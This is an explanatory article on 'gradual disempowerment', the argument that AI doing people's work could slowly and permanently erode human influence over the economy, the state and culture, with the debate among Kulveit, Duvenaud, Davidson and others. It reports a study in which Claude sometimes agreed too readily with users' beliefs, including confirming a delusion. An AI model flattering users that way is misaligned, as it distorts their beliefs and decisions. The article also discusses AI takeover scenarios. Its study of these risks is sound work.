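3. As AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
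4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If the losses continue together, people could become unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps even unable to get what they need to survive.

None of this requires an AI system to deceive anyone or seize power. Duvenaud told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals. He estimated a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. That is one researcher's judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against.

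A loss of influence also has to be permanent to count as the catastrophe the argument describes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a permanent loss as one that people will never have a realistic way to reverse. Delegating a task to AI is not enough, because people may still be able to take the task back. For example, a city that lets software run its traffic lights has lost nothing permanently if it can still vote to replace the software.

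Parts of the argument predate the 2025 paper. In the essay "What failure looks like" (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI would make society much better at pursuing goals it can measure, such as profits, than goals it can't, until people could no longer correct its course. This would be Goodhart's law applied to a whole civilisation. In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described a "multipolar" failure, involving many powerful AI systems rather than a single dominant one. In this scenario, companies run by AI trade mostly with each other, with nobody in charge of the whole, and together they use up resources that people need to live. In *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (2024), Eisenpress asked whether an AI takeover could happen gradually. The 2025 paper added a fuller explanation of why institutions serve people in the first place.

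### Why institutions respond to people

Suppose a government wants to break up a peaceful demonstration. Voters can remove the government at the next election, which is an example of explicit alignment. But the government also needs police officers to carry out the order, clerks to process the arrests and everyone else to turn up for work the next day. Any of them might refuse, and a government that expects refusals may never give the order. Nobody designed this implicit alignment as a safeguard, so people may not notice when it disappears.

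A government's need for human staff doesn't always protect the public. Australia's Robodebt scheme depended on officials, and many of them carried on despite the warnings. But some people did object, and software in their place might not have.

The two kinds of alignment also support each other. Politicians respect election results partly because citizens who feel cheated can strike or stop paying taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect voting to have less effect as the state comes to need people less, even if elections continue.

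### The economy

Companies replace workers when a machine does the job more cheaply. In the past, displaced workers could usually find other work that machines couldn't do, but AI might learn the new jobs too. A company that kept its human staff out of loyalty would then have higher costs than its rivals. Even before AI can do a job, fewer students will train for it if they expect it to be automated by the time they qualify, and investors will have less reason to pay for their training.

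Workers are also customers, so an economy that pays most of its income as wages has to produce much of what workers want. The table shows, with invented figures, two ways this could change.

| | Today | Very fast growth | Slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Share paid as wages | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Wages | 60 | 100 | 30 |

If growth is very fast, workers can buy two-thirds more than today, but their wages make up only a tenth of all income, so businesses have less reason to care what they want. This is *relative disempowerment*, in which people may live well but have a shrinking share of influence over what happens. If growth is slower, wages fall by half, and people may no longer be able to get what they need. This is *absolute disempowerment*, and it could happen even at steady wages if AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity.

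The rest of the income goes to owners, who are people too. Many workers own shares through a pension, and a government could tax owners and share out the money. A lower wage share doesn't by itself end human control of the economy. That would happen only if owners also left more and more decisions to AI because those who interfered earned less. The researcher Tom Davidson has questioned whether owners would lose control in this way. His objection wouldn't apply to Meir Dan-Cohen's imaginary company, which has no owners left.

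### The state

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI companies paid most taxes, drones did the fighting and software decided benefit claims, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

The closest existing comparison is the *rentier state*, which gets much of its revenue from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Some Gulf monarchies use oil money to pay for generous public services, so their citizens can live comfortably while having little say in politics.

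It is less clear that oil money causes the lack of democracy. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. A decade later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests strong institutions may survive a change in where the state gets its money.

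But AI might strain those institutions more than oil does. An oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI replaced them as well as taxpayers, citizens would lose forms of influence they keep even in the richest oil monarchies.

### Culture

Ideas, stories and customs used to spread only through human minds. Many harmful ideas spread this way, but ideas that people couldn't understand or remember soon died out. AI systems now write, summarise and recommend much of what people read. An idea may therefore also spread because AI systems can understand it and easily pass it on, whether or not it suits people.

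Small preferences could have large effects if they compound. Suppose there are two versions of a family recipe, one a list of exact quantities and the other a story about how a grandmother cooked it. Cooks like both equally, and both start out equally common, but AI assistants pass on the list 10% more often. If each round of copying starts from the results of the last, the list will be almost seven times as common as the story after 20 rounds, even though nobody decided to get rid of the story.

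Researchers have found preferences that could start such a process. In the experiment on product descriptions, language models chose GPT-4's text far more often than people did. Another study found that companies with many machine readers cut back on words that software scored as negative. However, neither study followed many rounds of copying. Cooks who value the story can also keep telling it to each other.

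### How the losses could reinforce each other

Influence in one area can help people regain it in another. Workers who lose their bargaining power can vote for a government that restores it, and people with a bad government can criticise it in books and newspapers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose all these remedies at once. Companies that grow rich from AI could pay for lobbying to win favourable laws, and for media that persuade people to accept those laws.

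A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If wages collapsed, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. Nobody would have to be poor, but citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state came to depend less on them. If a later government cut the payments, citizens couldn't strike, because they would have no jobs. The basic income would be safe only as long as votes, courts and public opinion still influenced the government.

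### Where adaptation fits in

The argument is mainly about AI replacing people, but most people who serve an AI system do so because it still can't work without them. A warehouse picker has to keep up with the scanner, but the warehouse can't send out orders without pickers, and they can strike. By the logic of implicit alignment, pickers under strict software have more influence than former pickers replaced by robots. People serving software is therefore not, by itself, gradual disempowerment.

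Serving the software could be an early stage of permanently losing influence. Software that divides a job into small, standard steps and records each one also gives a company what it needs to automate the job. People may then supervise the machines for a while, until the company no longer needs supervisors. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. But supervision may also last. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) argues that imperfect automation is no more a first step towards perfect automation than jumping halfway across a canyon is a first step towards reaching the other side. AI has improved a great deal since then and can now fully automate some work it previously did imperfectly, but predicting that it will replace the supervisors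 in a particular job still requires evidence about that job.

Much of the harm from adaptation is immediate. An Uber driver who loses an account because of an unfair rating needs a fair appeal now, whether or not society ever loses control of AI. Treating that case only as a warning of something bigger would do little to help the driver.

Adaptation may matter mainly because it can make AI systems hard to remove. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, starts from the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time will succeed four times in a row only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). One way to make a system more reliable is to simplify its surroundings, which Floridi called enveloping. Waymo first deployed its self-driving cars, with safety drivers on board, in sunny Phoenix suburbs with new roads laid out on a grid. Skorburg expects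 companies to simplify human work in much the same way. He fears this more than an AI rebellion, because it could lead to handovers that people can't easily reverse.

A hospital could hand control to an AI system without anyone intending it. The hospital changes its records to suit the system, trains new doctors to work with it and stops hiring people who can work without it. Ten years later, the doctors object to one of the system's rules. They could in theory switch the system off, but the old records no longer exist, and few of the doctors have ever worked without it, so they lack the skill to run the hospital differently. They have also lost influence with managers, who have little reason to listen to people who can't offer a working alternative.

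The evidence on whether using AI erodes people's skills is mixed. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the AI, and in 22.4% afterward when they worked without it. Because the study compared two periods, something else may have changed between them. The customer support workers who had used an AI assistant, by contrast, remained faster when it broke down.

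The other steps from adaptation to permanent disempowerment have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Step | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People adapt to software | Surveys, experiments and interviews from several countries | How often people also lose their say |
| People lose the skill to work without it | Mixed results from a few jobs | Studies over many years |
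| People lose the standing to change it | Single cases, such as Danish homeowners who had no right to complain about a preliminary valuation | How common this is, and how long it lasts |
| Institutions need fewer people | Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, but engineers still direct it | A fall in the need for people across a whole economy or state |
| Institutions that need fewer people ignore them | A disputed comparison with oil states | A case in which AI was the reason |
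| Losses in the economy, state and culture reinforce each other | Known links between wealth, politics and media | A case in which AI drove the whole cycle |

Researchers haven't agreed on what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to look for thresholds beyond which human influence is in critical danger, but nobody knows where these are.

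### People who let an AI assistant decide

Two of the six researchers, Douglas and Duvenaud, have since helped to look for disempowerment on a much smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study counts a person as disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering under this definition, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS.

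To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

| What the AI could distort | A severe example | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs of actual harm |
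|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | The user lets Claude make many decisions in different parts of life | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, sent its answer word for word and came back for the next message. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

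Claude more often agreed too readily with what users already believed than invented falsehoods, which it rarely did. Users then built on its agreement. They also seemed to like conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, giving these a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general, although ratings were lower where users showed signs of regretting what they had done. AI companies use people's preferences to train their models, so this could teach a model to give answers that people enjoy but later regret. When the researchers tested one preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts, it neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers much.

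Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise came at about the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and the researchers couldn't identify the cause. The share also rose within sensitive subjects, so people talking more about those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But vulnerable people may have come to make up more of those leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

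The study is also limited to one company's assistant, and people who use a different one may have different problems. It looked at each conversation separately, so it missed people who realised their mistake later and never told Claude. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but that is a generous test, since choosing one of the four levels at random would come that close at least half the time.

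The findings also provide little evidence about whether institutions still need people, which is the core of the gradual disempowerment argument. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection through teams of people and AI. Suppose a writer lets an assistant choose what to say, and together they produce articles faster than anyone working alone. Publishers may then prefer such pairs, and more of what people read will reflect values that no writer chose. This could happen before AI replaced any writers. The study found people who delegated this much, but it didn't test whether they outcompete others.

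### Would people resist?

People who lose their jobs, privacy or political influence usually resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment overlook this. He examined the argument by Kulveit and colleagues and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until it collapses. Jedlička found that all the feedback in both scenarios makes matters worse. Real societies also have feedback in which a change provokes a reaction against it.

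How people react depends on what they think is happening. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and may bring it down, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers may protest against AI after layoffs that had nothing to do with it, or act before AI can replace them. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become powerful enough to change how AI develops. If people expected to lose their influence to AI, their reaction could then help prevent that loss.

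Jedlička's historical examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects similar conflicts between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost out because of it. The second group may be better organised this time, because it could include many highly skilled professionals. He also expects the outcome to differ between the United States, China and the European Union, whose institutions have little in common.

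These examples show that people resist new machines, but not that they succeed. The Luddites failed to stop the power loom. Jedlička accepts that the effects of such revolts were often short-lived, and that a government that crushes one may end up stronger. He also thinks gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. His critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that human influence would decline smoothly, but less reason to doubt that it could be lost permanently.

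Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to defeat it. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and one restricts AI and grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 5%. After 25 years, the second economy will be about twice as large as the first, and its government can buy more weapons and offer investors more. But the first country will also be 64% richer than when it started, and its voters may think restricting AI is worth the slower growth. Whether competition defeats resistance depends on how large the gap is and whether the stronger country uses its advantage.

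The US elections of 3 November 2026 tested public resistance to data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. CNBC counted 41 local measures, in 10 states, to restrict their construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. In Texas, opposition extended to statewide politicians. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the newly elected senator James Talarico has called for an end to a tax break for data centres whose projected cost is approaching 3.3 billion dollars. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a halt to construction until the state legislature could pass restrictions.

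AI companies built more data centres, people living nearby objected, and they used their votes to slow construction. This is the thermostat that Jedlička finds missing from the scenarios, and voters didn't need a theory of disempowerment for it to work. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among their concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution.

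The same motives could make the resistance easy to buy off. A company that built its own clean power plant and paid the town's electricity bills might win the next vote, even though its AI would replace just as many workers. It could also build in the next county, so each town would protect itself without slowing AI overall. Limits that covered a whole state or country would be harder to avoid, so what happens next in Texas matters more than the number of towns that voted no.

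The votes also worked because local politicians still need voters. They show that people can act while they have the power to do so, but not whether voting will still work if governments come to need people much less. People also need a reason to act in time. Those who live next to a data centre have one, because it is noisy and may raise their electricity bills. Many of the people who let Claude run their personal lives gave it a thumbs-up, so they may see less reason to act.

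## Do people end up serving the software, its owners or the institution?

The residents who voted against data centres knew whom they were opposing, because a company wanted to build on a particular site. A warehouse picker may find it harder to say whom the scanner's targets serve. The scanner gains nothing when the picker works faster. The warehouse's owners probably benefit, but they may never have heard of the targets, and the supervisor who enforces them may feel as bound by them as the picker does.

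The answer affects which remedies could work. If owners choose the system and profit from it, workers can bargain with them and governments can regulate them. If nobody is in charge, new owners might run the warehouse in much the same way.

Karl Marx, the labour theorist Harry Braverman and Cory Doctorow think that people serve the owners. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, thinks that if most people ever lose their influence, it will go either to AI systems with the wrong aims or to a few people. Jan Kulveit and his coauthors fear that people could end up serving institutions that no one controls, not even the people at the top.

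### The owner behind the machine

In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote that the factory worker becomes "an appendage of the machine". In *Capital* (1867), Marx blamed the way capitalists use machinery rather than the machinery itself. He argued that machinery could shorten the working day, but that capitalists tend to use it to lengthen the day because an expensive machine earns nothing while idle.

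Braverman, a former coppersmith, explained in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) how owners gain control of the work itself. Skilled machinists used to decide which tool to use and how fast to cut. Since only they knew how to do the job, they largely decided how long it took. From the 1880s the engineer Frederick Taylor timed such workers so that managers could plan each job in an office and hand out instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. His book founded *labour process theory*, which studies who controls the details of a job and why.

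Dividing up the work also makes it cheaper, as the mathematician Charles Babbage noticed in 1832. Suppose a repair takes two hours of planning by a skilled mechanic at £30 an hour and six hours of work that a labourer could do at £12 an hour. The repair costs £240 if the mechanic does everything, but £132 if a labourer carries out the mechanic's plan. In an eight-hour day, one mechanic can plan four repairs while three labourers do nothing but carry out the plans. In a warehouse, software does the mechanic's part by choosing the shelf and the route, so the company no longer needs pickers who know where everything is.

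On this view the software only carries out an employer's choice. The historian David Noble tested the idea on automated machine tools in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways of automating these tools. In one, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements. In the other, called numerical control, programmers in an office wrote the movements out. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took decisions away from the shop floor. Another reason was that the US Air Force, which paid for much of the development, wanted aircraft parts that were very hard to cut by hand.

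Critics of Braverman have pointed out that employers sometimes do better by trusting skilled workers than by dividing up their jobs. The Soviet Union is also a problem for his theory. In 1914 Lenin condemned Taylor's system as enslavement by the machine, but in 1918, once in power, he urged Russians to study and teach it. Braverman replied that the Soviet Union had copied capitalist methods. Still, the people running state factories had much the same reasons to take decisions away from workers, even without a private owner. "Owner" therefore has to include whoever controls the workplace, which extends the theory to benefits agencies as well as companies.

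Doctorow applies this way of thinking to AI in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, published in June 2026. The publisher's summary, on Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026), urges readers to ask who a technology does things for and who it does them to. A cyclist and an assembly-line worker both depend on a machine, but only the cyclist decides where to go. The book uses the cyclist as an example of a centaur and the worker as an example of a reverse centaur, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI*.

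Doctorow thinks investors are paying for the chance to replace workers. In a lecture quoted by Willison (2025), he describes a boss who dismisses a worker, keeps half the salary and gives the other half to the AI company. On a salary of £40,000, each would get £20,000. But if the employer could no longer find trained staff and had only one possible supplier, that supplier could raise its price to almost £40,000. The employer would then also be working largely for the owner of the software.

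Sometimes a company keeps one worker to take the blame for an AI system's mistakes. *The Reverse Centaur* (Blodgett, 2026) gives Doctorow's example of a radiologist who signs off an AI system's reading of X-rays. If the system misses a tumour, the radiologist is at fault because they signed the diagnosis. Doctorow calls such a person an "accountability sink". He makes a similar point on Pluralistic about a summer reading guide from the publisher Hearst that recommended books a chatbot had made up. The freelance writer who used the chatbot took the blame in public.

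Doctorow's argument explains who gains in cases like these, and it fits Uber's dynamic pricing well. It is less helpful when the owner also loses. Robodebt ended up costing the Australian government money, and no shareholder profited from the journal rankings that captured C. Thi Nguyen's values.

### Davidson's case that some people would stay in charge

If AI could do nearly all work, owners would no longer need most workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the owners might then lose control themselves. Davidson examined this argument and found that the convincing versions either require *misaligned* AI, which pursues aims its developers or users would reject, or end with a few people holding power. He considers both dangerous, but neither involves well-behaved AI leaving everyone powerless.

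He argues first that even if nobody earned wages, the owners of companies, land and computers would still have an income, and they could have AI invest it as skilfully as anyone else's. Even if AI systems could earn wages, they would be easy to copy, and the copies would compete until their pay barely covered the cost of running them. They could save little, and governments could tax whatever they did save.

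Davidson expects people with money to keep their influence over culture as well. AI might produce most songs and news, but people would still choose what to spend their time and money on. Some would get hooked on things that harmed them, but others would see how badly those people were doing and copy people who were flourishing.

He also doubts that the heads of leading states and AI companies would compete until they lost everything. There are probably only a few dozen such people, and truthful AI advisers could warn them where they were heading. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cheating less attractive. Suppose two countries each gain 3 points in every year that both hold back from a dangerous race, and 1 point in every year that both take part. A country that breaks the agreement gains 5 points that year, but both countries race every year after that. Over ten years,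 keeping the agreement brings 30 points and breaking it in the first year brings 14. The calculation assumes the victim can still retaliate. If one year's lead in AI were enough to win permanently, the threat of losing later gains wouldn't deter anyone.

Davidson thinks people have time to deal with a slow loss of influence, because they can study and correct it as it happens, using AI to help. He would work first on the risk of a coup or a sudden AI takeover, which might leave no second chance.

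Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent. If an AI system shared their aims and had better judgement, keeping control could be a serious mistake, much like leaving important decisions to a ten-year-old. There is some narrow evidence that people overrule machines too often. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that used a computer-scored test to recommend applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner. The companies could easily check how long people stayed, but Davidson's argument depends on the AI system sharing people's aims, which would be much harder to check.

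In rough notes written after a couple of days' work, Davidson guessed that a world in which aligned AI leaves everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. When he tried to write the strongest opposing case, he found it more convincing than he had expected. In that case, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, and companies stop selling AI that tells the truth.

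Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit replied that if it means only that AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, people could still lose their influence. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, he said, the problem disappears, but only because the definition rules it out. Davidson accepted the distinction, but even with AI that is aligned only in the first sense, he worries much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

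### The king and the customs office

Kulveit's main objection is that Davidson wrongly pictures states and large companies as controlled by a few dozen people. Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge is often more a servant of the organisation than its master.

His example is the British monarch. In the thirteenth century, the king had considerable say over the customs duties that officials collected for him, and he could spend the money. The modern tax authority, which descends from those officials, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king does not set the taxes or decide how to spend the money. He also has a legal right to refuse a bill that Parliament has passed, but no monarch has done so since 1708, and one who tried today would probably put the monarchy at risk. People who own AI companies or hold high office could end up with similar powers that would be too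 risky to use.

Kulveit thinks AI would sharpen the question of whom a government's systems obey. If they serve the state in general, politicians may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship, which both citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Duvenaud describes a messier possibility, in which a government adopts an AI system slightly more capable than people and its factions fight over the system's instructions. Some want it to promote world peace, while others want it to put their own country first. The system ends up with conflicting instructions and concentrates on making some part of the state grow, which none of the factions intended.

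One reader objected that kings did not lose their power slowly and subtly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649, James II lost his throne in 1688, and the French executed Louis XVI in 1793. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to kings who refused. The closest parallel would be AI taking over some countries by force and the rest then surrendering, but gradual disempowerment was supposed to be different from a sudden takeover like that. Another reader added that medieval kings had always depended on the nobles, who put up with a king because they needed someone to settle their disputes.

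The readers are right about the history, and it supports Davidson in another way. Parliament took the king's power, and the people who ran Parliament used it for their own purposes, so the power didn't pass to an institution that nobody controlled. But Kulveit's example shows that a title, a legal right and an income can outlast the power that once came with them. Davidson needs some reason to think that shares in an AI company would keep giving their owners power.

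Duvenaud prefers the example of the English aristocracy. He told Wiblin that aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see industry growing, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He thinks they even became slightly poorer, though this is only partly true. Landowners with coal under their fields or houses in growing cities often did very well, and the Duke of Westminster's family still owns much of Mayfair, one of the most expensive parts of London. But those who depended on farm rents did much worse after cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s.

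In a comment on Kulveit (2025), *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett argued that if people in general peacefully lost their power to AI, the result might be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that most people don't regret the aristocracy's decline. Duvenaud disagrees with this reasoning. When someone suggested regarding AI systems as people and gradually sharing control with them, he asked whether this was "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over". He argued that any takeover will look good to people who change their values to favour the winner. His concern is whether the winner will care about people. The aristocrats lost power to other human beings, and most could go on living comfortably among them.

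### Deals that leave owners weaker

The other replies to Davidson try to explain how owners could lose control without anyone taking it. David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, expects some to give it up knowingly. A ruler or company head might accept a bargain that brings a hundred years of wealth and power, after which AI takes full control of their domain. Those who accept gain an advantage in the meantime, so rivals who care more about the distant future may have to accept similar terms to survive. Krueger also thinks leaders could fail to cooperate because they can't agree on how to divide the gains.

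Davidson asked why such people wouldn't hand over to AI that represented their interests. Krueger replied that he expects safe AI to perform worse. Suppose half of all wealth belongs to cautious owners, who use only AI they trust and earn 4% a year, and half to reckless owners, who earn 6%. After 50 years, the cautious owners would be seven times as rich, but their share of all wealth would have fallen from 50% to 28%. If safe AI earned just as much, their share wouldn't fall at all. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much worse safe AI performs, which nobody can yet measure.

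Duvenaud replied that people who live on investments depend more on the state to protect their property than people who can also work. A worker who loses all their savings can live on next month's wages, while a pensioner who loses the pension may go hungry. He also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, so this barrier may be temporary. Another participant noted that the barrier kept out AI investors at least as much as human ones. It would therefore concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, which is the danger Davidson emphasises.

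Consumers may have less control over culture than Davidson assumes. Kulveit argues that people get many of their preferences from the culture around them, so whoever produces most of it also shapes what people want. Even a very rich person can pick up political ideas from anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money. One reader recalled that the French court read Voltaire, although he criticised the powerful, because no equally witty writer was on its side. The same reader thought AI might make such cases less likely, because even a poorly funded cause could afford good writing.

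Better advice may not solve these problems either. Steven Byrnes's proposed "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which came up in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, holds that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't give them wisdom they don't already have. Leaders often choose bad advisers now, and a leader who doesn't want to question a favourite belief could choose an AI that never brings it up. Developers could instead build an AI that pushes leaders to think harder, but then the developers or the AI would partly steer the leaders' decisions.

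Duvenaud is unsure, and says his view depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together. In his example, several states in an arms race each have a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also rush to make threats they can't take back, or the weaker states might refuse any deal because they expect it to ruin them later. Davidson also raised a question about the argument that losses reinforce each other. The economy, the state and culture influence one another and still serve people fairly well today, so it isn't obvious why they wouldn't keep each other on course.

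### Who can switch it off?

The three views lead to different expectations about what happens when the people in charge want to change a system.

| Whom people serve | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Owners | Owners can change or switch off the system at a cost they can bear, and do so when they would gain from it |
| A few powerful people, or misaligned AI | The people at the top keep this ability unless AI deceives or disobeys them, while everyone else loses influence |
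| Institutions that nobody controls | Even the people at the top can't afford to change the system when it harms them, and replacing them makes little difference |

Companies do sometimes switch off their systems. In 2021 the American property website Zillow closed its business of buying and reselling homes because its software couldn't forecast prices well enough. It wrote off hundreds of millions of dollars and cut about a quarter of its staff, but survived. The Swedish payments company Klarna had boasted that its AI assistant did the work of 700 people, but in 2025 it started recruiting people for customer service again after quality suffered. New leaders can matter too. For years Uber refused to let passengers tip through its app. It began to allow tips in June 2017, the same week investors forced out its chief executive, although unhappy drivers and a rival that already allowed tipping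 had also put pressure on it.

The best evidence for the view that institutions escape control comes from Britain's state-owned Post Office. Its accounting system, Horizon, reported missing money in branches where none was missing. Prosecutors, usually the Post Office itself, charged more than 900 people who ran branches. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon's faults had caused false shortfalls, yet branches were still using it in 2025 because efforts to replace it had run late. By then the state had paid victims more than £1 billion. Neither the government nor taxpayers had anything to gain from this. But a public inquiry concluded that some senior staff had known, or should have known, that the system could make errors. They could have stopped the prosecutions long before anyone could replace the software.

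Competition can also take away a choice that an owner formally has. Suppose a delivery company earns 100, and its costs are 95 with routing software and 104 without it. Switching the software off would turn a profit of 5 into a loss of 4. If a law made all its rivals switch theirs off too, prices could rise and the company might survive. Marx wrote that competition forces its laws on individual capitalists from outside. His theory is therefore closer to Kulveit's than readers might expect from Doctorow's question about whom a technology serves.

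People also don't need to understand a system to benefit from it. Many managers in the OECD's survey couldn't follow their software's logic, and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* remarked that many chief executives don't seem to understand most of what happens in their companies. A critic answered that companies still mostly serve their shareholders, which is why people are happy to buy shares. For now, this argument and the cases of Zillow, Klarna and Uber favour the view that people serve owners, at least in private companies. They don't show what would happen if AI did most of the work, because these companies could still replace the software with people.

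Researchers could study breakdowns to track how long owners remain able to do without their AI systems. The support staff in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study could keep working when their AI assistant failed. If similar failures stopped more of a company's work each year, its owners would be becoming less able to do without the system, whatever their legal rights.

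## What can keep these systems serving people?

Owners who can change their software don't always have a reason to. Uber, for example, could have let passengers tip years before it did. Most remedies either give the people affected some power or give owners a reason not to ignore them. Laws can let workers challenge decisions or limit how fast a company can require them to work. Unions can win a say over a system before the company installs it. Proposals for preventing gradual disempowerment aim more broadly to preserve people's influence over society, but hardly anyone has tried them.

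### Rights against automated decisions

The European Union relies on several overlapping laws, one of which doesn't exist yet.

| Law | What it requires | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | With some exceptions, no important decision about a person by software alone | Anyone whose personal data an organisation uses | In force since 2018 |
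| Platform Work Directive | Information about automated systems, human review, limits on data | People who do platform work | National laws due by 2 December 2026; four countries met the date |
| AI Act, employment rules | Notice to workers and human oversight | Job applicants and workers, if the software counts as high-risk AI | Due to apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Quality Jobs Act | Undecided, but probably rules on algorithmic management | Employees in general | Awaiting the Commission's proposal |

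The GDPR's rule applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having someone approve whatever the software recommends. When drivers challenged the closure of their accounts, Uber argued that its staff had been involved in the decisions. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam rejected this argument for some of the drivers, finding that the staff's role was little more than symbolic. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

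Privacy law is less useful against a system that is merely harsh. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that software can comply with data protection rules and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. A warehouse could record a picker's scans lawfully, explain exactly how it uses them, and still demand 100 items an hour.

The Platform Work Directive regulates management more directly. If a platform controls how people work, the law presumes they are its employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can contest decisions that affect their working conditions and have a person review the significant ones, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) explains. Platforms have two weeks to answer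 a request for review. They may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

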